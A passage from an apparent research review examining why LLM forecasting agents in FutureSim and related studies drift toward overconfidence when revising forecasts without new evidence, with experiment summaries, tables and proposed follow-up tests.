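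The agent may also have misinterpreted the lack of new articles. FutureSim's standard prompt describes the news database as updated daily. If the researchers kept that wording in the frozen-news run, an agent searching in February for signs of a change would have found none and might have concluded that the change hadn't happened. This is the same error as in the earlier merger example. The agent could have noticed that the archive had stopped, because the simulation reports the number of new articles each day.

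The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the agent took the lack of new articles to mean that nothing was happening, telling it that the archive had stopped should fix the problem. That information alone would not help if the agent was counting its own earlier forecasts as evidence.

The instructions may have contributed too. The standard prompt invites the agent to update at every step and says that updating is rewarded when new evidence arrives, but it does not tell the agent to leave a forecast alone when there is no new evidence. GPT 5.5 was also the most active of the five agents in the main experiment, and a less active model might have advanced the calendar and kept its first forecasts.

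GPT 5.5 can score below zero without repeatedly revising its forecasts. It scored far below zero when it forecast each question once, a day before resolution, using the results of a single search. It also scored far below zero in a full simulation with its reasoning turned off. Thin evidence or little reasoning can therefore make its forecasts overconfident from the start. But that can't explain the frozen-news result, where only the later forecasts scored below zero.

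The main limitation is that the frozen-news run tested only GPT 5.5. That model was the best forecaster of the five, so the problem is not confined to weak models, but nobody knows whether Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro would have drifted in the same way, or how much GPT 5.5's result would vary if the researchers repeated the run.

### Later runs

No other group appears to have repeated the frozen-news run, and no results from newer models seem to be available. GLM 5.2 has since been tested in FutureSim with news arriving, and it did no better than GLM 5.1. Training data from after March 2026 may contain the answers to the original questions, so a fair test of models trained on it would require new questions.

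One other group, Wu and Lu (2026), has used FutureSim with news arriving. In *CauProphet*, they followed 24 questions from December 29, 2025, to January 14, 2026. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode, in ReAct (a basic loop of reasoning and tool use), and in their own system, CauProphet, which keeps a structured record of its causal hypotheses. All three systems had positive skill scores, both on average before the questions resolved and on the day of resolution.

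Wu and Lu also report the average probability each system gave to the true answer. The score is twice that probability minus the sum of squared probabilities, so their figures are enough to calculate the sum of squares, which measures how concentrated the forecasts were.

| System | Skill score, before → at resolution | Probability on the true answer | Sum of squared probabilities (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
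| ReAct | 0.049 → 0.092 | 13.2% → 16.9% | 0.215 → 0.246 |
| OpenCode | 0.035 → 0.006 | 12.6% → 15.0% | 0.217 → 0.294 |
| CauProphet | 0.080 → 0.085 | 14.7% → 16.3% | 0.214 → 0.241 |

Before resolution, the three systems' forecasts were almost equally concentrated. By the day of resolution, all three had become more concentrated and had put more probability on the true answer. But OpenCode's forecasts became so concentrated that this canceled out the gain from putting more probability on the true answer, and its score fell almost to zero. Its top-1 accuracy rose from 22.0% to 29.2% in the same comparison, so the agent would have seemed to be improving if judged by accuracy alone.

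Overconfidence would produce this pattern, and OpenCode is also the harness in which Qwen's score fell. But news was arriving, so the added confidence may have been a response to new evidence. With 24 questions, a few confident mistakes could account for the whole difference. Wu and Lu did not freeze the archive, so their experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the frozen-news result.

### A cleaner experiment

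A more decisive experiment would start every run from the same stored forecasts, as the shared-start experiment did. It would also keep the model, the questions and the number of sessions the same, and would withhold all resolved answers until the end. The researchers could then compare five conditions:

- The agent cannot revise, so its first forecasts stand.
- The agent returns for many sessions, but the date never changes and it can open only articles it has already read. It learns nothing new, not even that time has passed, so a steady rise in confidence would have to come from the revising itself.
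- The date stays fixed in the same way, but the agent cannot see its earlier forecasts or notes. If its confidence now stays level, the earlier forecasts and notes were driving the rise.
- The date advances, and the agent knows that the archive has stopped. A passing deadline can now be evidence, but the absence of news cannot.
- The date advances, and the prompt still promises daily news. Any further rise in confidence would show how much the agent misreads silence.

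The researchers would need to test more than one model and run each condition several times to separate drift from random variation. They should record the probability assigned to the true answer and the sum of squared probabilities every day, because the score combines the two.

A full FutureSim run with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, costs about $50, and checking the free-form answers adds less than $50. Running the experiment five times in each of the five conditions would therefore cost less than $2,500, plus the use of one graphics processor for the search system.

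## Tests in which reasoning or conversation adds no information

In the frozen-news run, GPT 5.5 could still open old articles and see how other questions had resolved. Smaller experiments come closer to testing updates without any new evidence. In these, a model answers a question and then only reasons for longer, is asked to think again, or receives a message with no useful information. If its confidence rises while its accuracy stays the same, the extra text is the most likely cause.

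Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They show that language models can drift in this way, but not how often the models of late 2026 do.

### Reasoning step by step

He and colleagues measured whether reasoning pushes a model further toward the side it started on. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of beliefs:

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

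Here b is the belief before a step of reasoning and Δb is the change during that step. The Martingale Score, M, is the slope when Δb is regressed on b, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. With a slope of 0.05, two beliefs that start 20 points apart will be, on average, 21 points apart after one step.

A positive slope therefore spreads beliefs out from −β₀/M, with beliefs above that point rising on average and beliefs below it falling. If the point is near 50%, beliefs tend to move toward 0% or 100%.

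The experiment tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models assessed forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It did this with no special instructions, when told to doubt its first opinion, and when told to argue only for that opinion.

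With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The three exceptions all came from the paper decisions, when the model had instructions to argue for its first opinion. Forecasting had the smallest slopes, with a mean of 0.037 per reasoning step, compared with 0.103 for the contested opinions and 0.086 for the paper decisions. Of the 18 forecasting slopes, 15 were statistically significant.

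The forecasting mean includes the runs in which the model was told to be one-sided. The average drift is smaller but still above zero in the six runs without special instructions (0.031) and the six in which the model was told to doubt (0.018).

In debates about forecasting questions, by contrast, none of the 18 slopes was significant, and 12 were negative. So a longer exchange does not always entrench a belief, and having a copy of the model argue the other side may prevent this entrenchment.

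He et al. also found that settings with steeper slopes had higher (worse) Brier scores. For chain of thought on forecasting questions, a slope near zero went with a Brier score just under 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score above 0.25. The relationship held after they controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of question, but it is a correlation between settings. They did not establish the same link for the paper decisions. Reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so a positive slope doesn't mean the reasoning was useless.

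The main weakness is that the study measured belief with a judge model instead of having the forecasting models report their own probabilities. GPT-4o read the reasoning and gave its own probability after each step, "as an independent third-party observer". A rising number could mean that the text became more persuasive to the judge, not that the forecasting model would have submitted a higher forecast.

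The judge's readings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators. Different readers therefore interpreted the text similarly, but the model's own stated probability may not have followed the same path. Random error in the readings is a less likely explanation because, as Akke and colleagues showed, it usually pushes the slope down.

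### How far a small slope could carry a forecast

A slope of 0.037 looks harmless, but it applies to each step of reasoning. Suppose the slope stays constant and beliefs spread from 50%. Each step then multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 + M, so after n steps the belief is

bₙ = 0.5 + (b₀ − 0.5) × (1 + M)ⁿ

At a slope of 0.037, the distance doubles about every 19 steps. The middle column below applies this formula to a belief that starts at 60%. The last column instead uses the power rule for overweighted priors with α = 1.037, which gives the same slope near 50%.

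| Reasoning steps | Constant slope | Power rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | 71% | 70% |
| 40 | 93% | 85% |
| 60 | Above 100% | 97% |

The impossible entry in the last row shows that the slope can't stay constant forever. The table also shows little drift over short chains. In the largest comparison between judges, He and colleagues had 24,921 belief readings on 3,834 problems, or about 6.5 per problem. A chain of that length would move a 60% belief by only about two points. Large drift requires many more steps, and the experiment did not test whether the slope stays constant for that long.

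In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. They calculated the model's exact probability for each option at every turn. The average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled.

If forecasting agents behaved like this, updates without new evidence would do most of their damage early, and the projection in the table would be far too pessimistic. But the model in this test was given only a list of answers, without any reasoning. An agent that rereads its own written arguments and adds new ones each day might take longer to settle, or might never do so.

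The straight-line formula also fits FutureSim poorly, because FutureSim's questions have many possible answers. GPT 5.5 gave its leading candidate for prime minister of Nepal a probability of 34%. A slope that spreads beliefs away from 50% would lower that probability, while the power rule would raise it. The slopes from yes/no questions therefore can't predict the size of the drift in FutureSim, or even its direction for a leading answer below 50%.

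### Messages with nothing in them

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence depends on the information in a conversation or just on its length. Four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families played two games in which they guessed a city or an object from hints given one at a time. The researchers then replaced a real hint with a placebo, which consisted of the question of whether this was a valid hint and the answer "yes". They measured the model's confidence in its next guess.

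They measured confidence in five ways. *Stated confidence* is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes, which they requested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its guess is true or false. The table shows these two measures for the city game, using stated confidence without reasoning. Each cell gives the confidence before the hint, after a placebo and after a real hint.

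| Model | P(True): before / placebo / real hint | Stated confidence: before / placebo / real hint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 / 85.4 / 83.3 | 87.9 / 89.5 / 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2 / 88.1 / 95.2 | 71.3 / 73.7 / 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 / 35.9 / 50.0 | 68.9 / 67.8 / 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0 / 66.6 / 81.3 | 76.4 / 73.1 / 82.7 |

The placebo raised P(True) by 11.8 points for the smallest Llama model, more than a real hint did, and by 14.6 points for the largest Qwen model. P(True) stayed level or fell for the other two models.

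The placebo changed stated confidence much less, by an average of −0.7 points, with a range of −5.3 to +3.4 across both games and both ways of asking for it. Stated confidence is the more relevant measure for forecasting agents because they submit stated probabilities.

The placebo lowered confidence in 26 of the 40 combinations of model, game and measure. Its effect was statistically significant in 18, compared with 27 for real hints. Zhang and colleagues treat a fall after a placebo as a strength, especially for a measure they designed, which is based on whether the hints are sufficient to rule out every other answer. But if the model has learned nothing, it has no more reason to lower its confidence than to raise it. Their results show that empty messages can move confidence in either direction, but don't show a general upward drift.

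A request to think again contains almost as little information. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models 187 questions about causation and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They then told each model that they always asked for answers to be double-checked, and instructed it to think again carefully.

GPT-4o kept 98% of its answers, and its accuracy stayed at 67%, but the share of answers with a confidence of 95 or more rose from 40% to 66%. Answers at that confidence level were 80% accurate the first time and 76% accurate the second. The researchers had asked for brief replies, so the model didn't need a long written argument to become more confident.

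This closely matches the suspected failure in FutureSim, because the model stated its confidence, hardly changed its answers and received no new evidence. But the other two models did not show the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of high confidence rose from 78% to 84%, while its accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. Mistral Large 2's rate of high confidence fell from 86% to 78%, with no change in accuracy.

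### Debates in which both sides grow more confident

In a debate, the opponent's arguments give a model new information. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, accounted for this by recording the confidence of both sides. Only one side can win, so evidence that raises one side's chances must lower the other's by the same amount. Well-calibrated confidence therefore stays at 50% when averaged over both sides and many debates, however good the arguments are.

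Ten models took part in three-round debates on policy questions. After each speech, the model privately gave its probability of winning. In some debates it faced a copy of itself, and in some of those the prompt also stated that its chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
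| A copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In ordinary debates between copies of the same model, average confidence rose by about 11 points. Stating the correct probability in the prompt removed the initial overconfidence, but confidence still rose by 7 points. Most of that rise came in one round, and the increase from rebuttal to closing was not statistically significant.

These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, in whose debates beliefs about forecasting questions did not become entrenched, but the two experiments measured different things. Prasad and Nguyen asked each debater how likely it was to win, just after it wrote a speech for its own side. In He and colleagues' experiment, a judge read both sides and estimated the probability of an event.

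A forecasting agent resembles the debater if its notes argue for the forecast it already holds, and the judge if it sets out the case for each outcome before choosing a number. This difference could explain why debate looks harmful in one experiment and harmless in the other, but nobody seems to have varied this factor alone.

### Longer reasoning on questions with known answers

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after reasoning. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU, a test of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the option it chose. All seven models were more confident after reasoning, and confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones.

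Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since the models were already more confident in their right answers, which left less room for an increase. The calibration results are harder to dismiss. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Reasoning increased this error for five of the seven models, and for all seven when Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option both times.

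Reasoning improved GPT-4o's Brier score from 0.28 to 0.22 over all the questions and reduced its calibration error from 0.13 to 0.11. The benefit came from questions on which reasoning changed the answer. On the questions where the answer stayed the same, the model became more confident, its Brier score remained at 0.17, and its calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.09.

In one case, a model had to say which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model wrongly listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but it still chose a slow heartbeat, the correct answer. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it had answered immediately, even though its reasoning contradicted its choice.

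This measure has a limitation similar to that of P(True). After a page of reasoning that ends in one option, that option's letter is the most likely next word. Its probability may reflect how closely the answer follows from the text, and the model might state a lower probability if asked.

Other experiments varied the amount of reasoning in models trained to reason. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. But choosing only these questions leaves out every question that extra reasoning corrected. Accuracy on the remaining questions is zero, so any increase in confidence raises the calibration error. The figures therefore show that confidence rose on wrong answers, but not that reasoning made calibration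 worse overall.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models could judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently worsened calibration. The reasoning models were 48.7% accurate, while a system that could search was 89.3% accurate. That gap may partly reflect the fact that a search can find the experts' own assessment. Still, the comparison suggests that the models lacked information that more reasoning could not supply.

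*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that accuracy and confidence may both rise with more reasoning at first, but that confidence rises faster than accuracy once the reasoning budget passes some threshold. Its results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this description, but its evidence for the larger Llama 3.3 70B is incomplete.

### Why more reasoning helped in FutureSim

In FutureSim's own test, by contrast, reasoning improved the forecasts. Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings, with news arriving as usual. With reasoning turned off, its skill score was far below zero, although its accuracy suffered less. The score improved with greater effort up to the "high" setting, but "xhigh" brought no clear further gain.

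Some of the improvement probably came from more evidence. The agent made many more tool calls at high effort than at lower settings, so it may have read more articles as well as reasoned for longer. But without reasoning, skill fell sharply and accuracy fell less, which suggests that reasoning also helps the model choose its probabilities. Goel and colleagues observed that models spent much of their reasoning deciding what number to give.

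Reasoning can improve a forecast without new evidence because a quick answer doesn't use all the information the model already has. Suppose a question asks whether a court will rule by Friday, and an article says that the judges seem ready. A quick forecast might be 60%. With more reasoning, the model might take into account that Friday is two days away and that such rulings usually take weeks, and correct the forecast to 15%.

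Reasoning can make only a limited number of such corrections. Once the model has counted the days and considered how long rulings take, going over the same facts again should change little. That would fit the flat result above "high" effort, although other limits could also explain it. It also fits the results for GPT-4o on MMLU, where reasoning helped when it changed an answer but otherwise added unneeded confidence.

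The frozen-news run used GPT 5.5 at "xhigh", its highest reasoning setting, so extensive reasoning did not prevent overconfidence when the agent had to revise its forecasts for three months without news. This is consistent with the benefit of reasoning in the other runs, because an agent can need a lot of reasoning to make a good first forecast and still have no reason to change it the next day.

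The kind of training may also matter. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models He and colleagues tested. They did not study such models systematically, so this one result can't show that the training solves the problem. The increase in o3-mini's confidence in its wrong answers suggests that training a model to reason doesn't always prevent overconfidence.

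Akke and colleagues provide the main evidence from newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. The models' Martingale Scores were negative at every step, which means they overreacted to the data instead of entrenching their beliefs. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

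The models kept receiving new data, so this finding does not show what they would do without it. Overreaction to new data may hide a tendency to give the earlier belief too much weight.

### From one session to three months

The tests of added reasoning and conversation each lasted a single session, with a few steps of reasoning, one extra message or three rounds of debate. An agent in FutureSim works through 88 simulated days. The change in confidence per reasoning step can't be converted into a change per day, because drift within one session may not carry over to the next. The extra confidence disappears if the agent makes a fresh forecast each day, but if it starts from the previous day's number, even half a point of added confidence per day would come to 44 points over the simulation.

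The short tests also required the model to guess again, rate its confidence again or give another probability of winning. A forecasting agent can leave its forecast unchanged. The tests may therefore overstate drift in a long run if the agent usually does so, or understate it if the agent revises often and each revision adds another argument for the same answer.

These models also did not search an archive, keep notes for later sessions or learn how their earlier forecasts had turned out. A short test could therefore detect drift that feedback would have stopped, or miss drift that develops when a model rereads its own confident notes.

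## How a model's earlier answers come to count as evidence

An agent in FutureSim can find its earlier work in three places. The daily file of questions lists its current probabilities in a column called "my_prediction". A memory folder holds any notes it has written. Codex, the harness GPT 5.5 used in the main experiment, also keeps earlier reasoning in the context and shortens it when the context fills up. A model could treat this material as evidence in several ways, which call for different remedies. Most of the relevant experiments used arithmetic or quiz questions, and only a few results come from forecasting.

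### Errors in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) describes self-conditioning, an effect in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. In the test task, the model kept a running total using a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it received a word, looked up the number, added it to the total and reported the result without writing out any reasoning.

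Accuracy fell over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, controlling how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that carrying an old error forward didn't count as a new error.

The largest models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so conversation length was not their main problem. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another. Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate total for longer when its context included only its most recent turns.

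Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This counts against explaining the frozen-news run by self-conditioning, because GPT 5.5 was using its highest reasoning setting. But the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and the task gave them little need to. A forecasting agent, by contrast, keeps notes to consult later and has no equivalent of the task's dictionary to check them against. The experiment also measured errors rather than confidence, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

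Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' descriptions of failed agent runs. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping simulation) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because which step in a run was the mistake is often a matter of opinion.

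Goel and colleagues report a version of the effect in forecasting. They saw agents across models treat rationales and lessons in their notes as "hard-truths" and then make overconfident mistakes. They don't say how often this happened, or whether it happened in the frozen-news run. Goel and three of the other FutureSim researchers had worked on the running-total experiment, so they already had this pattern in mind when they read the agents' notes.

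### From a guess to a settled fact

This could happen without any large mistake. Suppose a model is forecasting which country will host a summit next month, and no new articles are arriving.

1. In the first session, the agent finds one article, in which a diplomat calls Oman a natural venue. It gives Oman 30% and writes that this is a guess based on a single remark.
2. In the second session, it finds nothing new and leaves the forecast alone. To save space, it shortens its note to "Oman is the leading candidate, with diplomatic support."
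3. In the third session, it reads the note and searches for "Oman summit preparations". The search returns the same diplomat's remark in a different newspaper. The agent doesn't search for any other country. It writes that reports continue to point to Oman, and raises the probability to 45%.
4. In the fourth session, it takes "reports continue to point to Oman" as a summary of several articles and raises the probability to 60%.

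The agent's only evidence is still one remark by one diplomat. If 30% was the right probability, naming Oman added an average of 0.09 points to the agent's score in the first session and adds nothing in the fourth, because 60% is twice the true chance. The doubt disappeared in the second session, when the forecast stayed the same, so a researcher who looked only at the probabilities would not see where the problem began.

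Agents often have good reason to shorten their notes. Goel and colleagues' harness limits the notes on each question to 1,000 characters, and the agent has to compress what it has learned before it moves to the next day.

Keeping the probability in the note would preserve some of the doubt, but a stated probability is a less reliable record than it seems. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. He later asked them, without advance warning, to decide whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

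In the four models that didn't use reasoning, confidence ratings chosen from a list of labels poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher rating only 53% to 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. The ratings were 5 to 26 points better at separating the answers a model later kept from those it withdrew. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how likely the model is to keep an answer. An agent that finds "80%" in its notes may be treating its earlier commitment to an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

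### Seeing its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether seeing an earlier answer makes a model more confident in it. Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes was right for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. A second prompt then asked for a final answer, and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. In some cases the researchers blanked out the advice, so the model learned nothing new.

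The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the correct Bayesian value, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees with the first answer | −30.0 | +8.6 |

The top row is close to an update without new evidence. The model's confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden and 21 points too high when that answer was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, the model never changed that answer.

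In a separate test with an easy question about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer about three quarters of the time, so it was not just copying what it was shown. The stated source of the visible answer also mattered. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model switched answers 13.1% of the time when it could see its own first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the researchers told it that the visible answer came from a different model, the two rates were nearly the same, at 33.2% and 31.3%.

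GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma model also stuck more closely to answers they could see. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models and found that they may favor their initial choices when they later evaluate the options.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, isolated the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own. They showed six open models a question with an answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models gave probabilities 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

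The models rated all four options for each question, including those they would not have chosen, so labeling an answer as the model's own was enough to raise confidence in it. No answers were shown without a label, so part of the gap in confidence could come from models discounting users' answers. But the models were also better calibrated when the answer was labeled as the user's, which suggests that they were too confident in answers labeled as their own.

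FutureSim applies this kind of label every day in its "my_prediction" column. In the shared-start experiment, the forecasts that agents inherited from Qwen3.6 Plus presumably appeared in that column too, which may help explain why the agents stayed close to them. Goel and colleagues did not test a neutral label.

These experiments let the model reconsider at most once, so they can't show whether its confidence would keep rising with each new session, as the frozen-news explanation requires, or rise once and then stay level.

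Criticism can instead lower a model's confidence. When advice contradicted a hidden first answer, the model reduced its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. It gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. When the first answer was visible, the overreaction to criticism partly offset the model's bias toward that answer, but the model was still 8.6 points too confident.

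An agent with a frozen archive gets no new reports that contradict its earlier forecast, so its attachment to that forecast could go unchecked. However, the shared-start experiment showed that real news isn't always enough to overcome this attachment. Unlike the fictitious adviser's feedback, news articles don't directly state that the model's answer is wrong.

### Empty material

An agent may also become more confident because it has found something that looks like evidence. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions whose answers were close to coin flips, such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that no analysis could settle the question. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the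 time when they also saw a full panel of market indicators.

A second experiment, using 24 combinations of an asset and a date, tested whether it mattered if the indicators were true. The models gave a probability 24.5% of the time when they saw a short panel with the price and a few indicators, and 37.6% of the time when they saw a full panel. When Aggarwal replaced every number in the full panel with one from an earlier date, the rate was 36.8%. The models were wrong to treat either full panel as a reason to answer, but not wrong to treat the two alike, since they had no way to detect the substitution.

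In a test of seven models, the share of questions they answered also rose with the amount of material, from zero with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. An agent that collects more background each day could make the same error, even if none of it is relevant to the question.

But these figures measure whether a model chose to answer, and 50% counted as an answer. In the first experiment, only 7.5% of responses with the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points from 50%. The average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 points with no data to 7.7 with the full panel. The study is therefore good evidence that empty material makes some models more willing to answer, but weak evidence that it makes their probabilities more extreme. In FutureSim, the closest equivalent would be an agent assigning probability to named outcomes when it should have left that probability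 unassigned.

The effect also depended heavily on the model. In the second experiment, three Claude models answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% of the time with either full panel. Four other models never answered. Both OpenAI models answered nearly every time whatever they saw, so the experiment can't show how much empty material would affect a model like GPT 5.5.

### Ten copies of one report

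Real evidence can mislead an agent that counts it more than once. Suppose Oman has a 20% chance of hosting the summit, and a report appears that is three times as likely if Oman will host as if it won't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the probability becomes 43%. A second independent report of the same strength would raise it to 69%, and a third to 87%.

If the second report is a copy of the first, its likelihood ratio has to take account of what the agent already knows:

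P(copy | first report, Oman hosts) / P(copy | first report, Oman doesn't host) = 1

Newspapers are equally likely to reprint an agency story whether or not it is correct, so ten reprints leave the probability that it is correct at 43%, while ten independent reports would raise it above 99.9%. Many real cases fall in between. If two reporters separately call the same official, the second article makes it less likely that the first misquoted the official, but no less likely that the official was wrong.

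Agents searching FutureSim's archive could make this error. Goel and colleagues removed duplicate articles, but different outlets may still have published rewritten versions of the same story. The search tool returns five passages, and several could come from the same article. If the archive is frozen, the same search will normally return the same passages every day. An agent that treats them as new confirmation would count the same report again in each session. Goel and colleagues do not report how often agents did this.

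Counting a report again and overweighting the prior can push a forecast in opposite directions. If a forecast puts "yes" at 43%, counting a supporting report again raises the probability to 69%. Squaring the odds, as in the earlier model of an overweighted prior, lowers it to 36%, because "no" is more likely. Researchers could look for forecasts like this one, in which the most-repeated report supports the less likely answer.

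### Pressure to revise

The task itself may encourage models to update without new evidence. FutureSim's standard prompt invites daily updates and warns that placeholder answers such as "Unknown" hurt the score. A model might interpret the two together as a request for a new and more definite number, but none of the experiments described here tested this hypothesis.

In the nearest test, one of Aggarwal's, telling the models to be thorough and diligent reduced the share of unknowable questions they answered from 54.0% to 47.6%. For some models the share rose, apparently because they took diligence to mean using the data. Telling them to judge first whether the question was knowable reduced the share to 10.2%. The wording of a task can therefore change whether models act on uninformative data, but neither instruction involved revising an earlier answer.

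FutureSim uses a proper score, which does not reward decisiveness, but training might. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the reward models used to train language models often favor confident responses, whether or not they are correct. But that would also make an agent's first forecast too confident, so it can't by itself explain why confidence would rise later.

Pressure to revise does not determine the direction of the revisions either. Suppose an agent makes a random change to one outcome's probability every day, typically of 2 points. After 88 days the probability will typically be about 19 points from where it started, and the expected score will have fallen by

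88 × 0.02² ≈ 0.035

for each outcome that wanders in this way. (This ignores the limits at 0% and 100%.) Needless revisions can therefore lower the score even if they have no upward bias. They would also raise the sum of squared probabilities on average, as growing overconfidence does, but they would often put a different answer in front.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes could act together, as they do in the Oman example, but they would lead to different results if researchers changed what the agent can see or what its prompt allows. The table applies when no news is arriving and researchers who hide the old forecast also remove it from the notes.

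| Suspected cause | Old forecast hidden, notes kept | Notes deleted, old forecast visible | Prompt permits the agent to change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent treats its notes as facts | Confidence keeps rising, because the one-sided arguments remain | The rise slows or stops | Fewer revisions, but most still go up |
| The agent is attached to its visible forecast | The rise stops | The rise continues | Fewer revisions, but most still go up |
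| The agent counts old reports again | The rise continues if the notes list old reports as new ones | The rise may get faster, because the agent has no record of what it has used | Little change, because the agent thinks it has new evidence |
| The task encourages revision | Forecasts vary from day to day without a steady rise | Revisions continue | Most revisions stop |

FutureSim includes partial tests of all three changes, but in each, news was available up to the date of the forecast. In one test, GPT 5.5 forecast each question a day before it resolved, with no limit on searches and without seeing any earlier forecast. Its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% when it revised its forecasts over three months. Its skill score did not improve significantly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the model distributing probability poorly among the possible outcomes.

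This test doesn't show whether rereading an earlier forecast makes the probabilities worse when there is no news, because each question got only one forecast. The agent also handled each question separately, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues stopped three models from keeping notes, and all three did worse. But news was arriving during the test, so the notes also preserved useful evidence. The researchers observed that agents with notes often kept a reasonable forecast when a search returned stale material, which fits the prediction about old reports. Their own harness included an instruction to revise only on new evidence. This came closest to testing the third change, but the harness also differed in other ways.

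Goel and colleagues did not report trying any of these changes with a frozen archive, so their results can't show which cause lowered GPT 5.5's score in the frozen-news run.

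## Records of agents revising forecasts as evidence arrives

The frozen-news run tested only one model. If forecasting agents commonly drift toward overconfidence, other records of repeated forecasting should show signs of it, such as scores that worsen when little news arrives. The best record for checking this comes from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that replays resolved Polymarket questions to agents on a fixed series of dates.

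### Twelve models forecasting on the same dates

Agents in FutureSim decide when to revise their forecasts. Ye and colleagues instead had every agent forecast each question on the same dates. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 230 events that opened and closed between March and May 2026. The events had 797 forecast dates in total, and each model made four separate attempts at each one.

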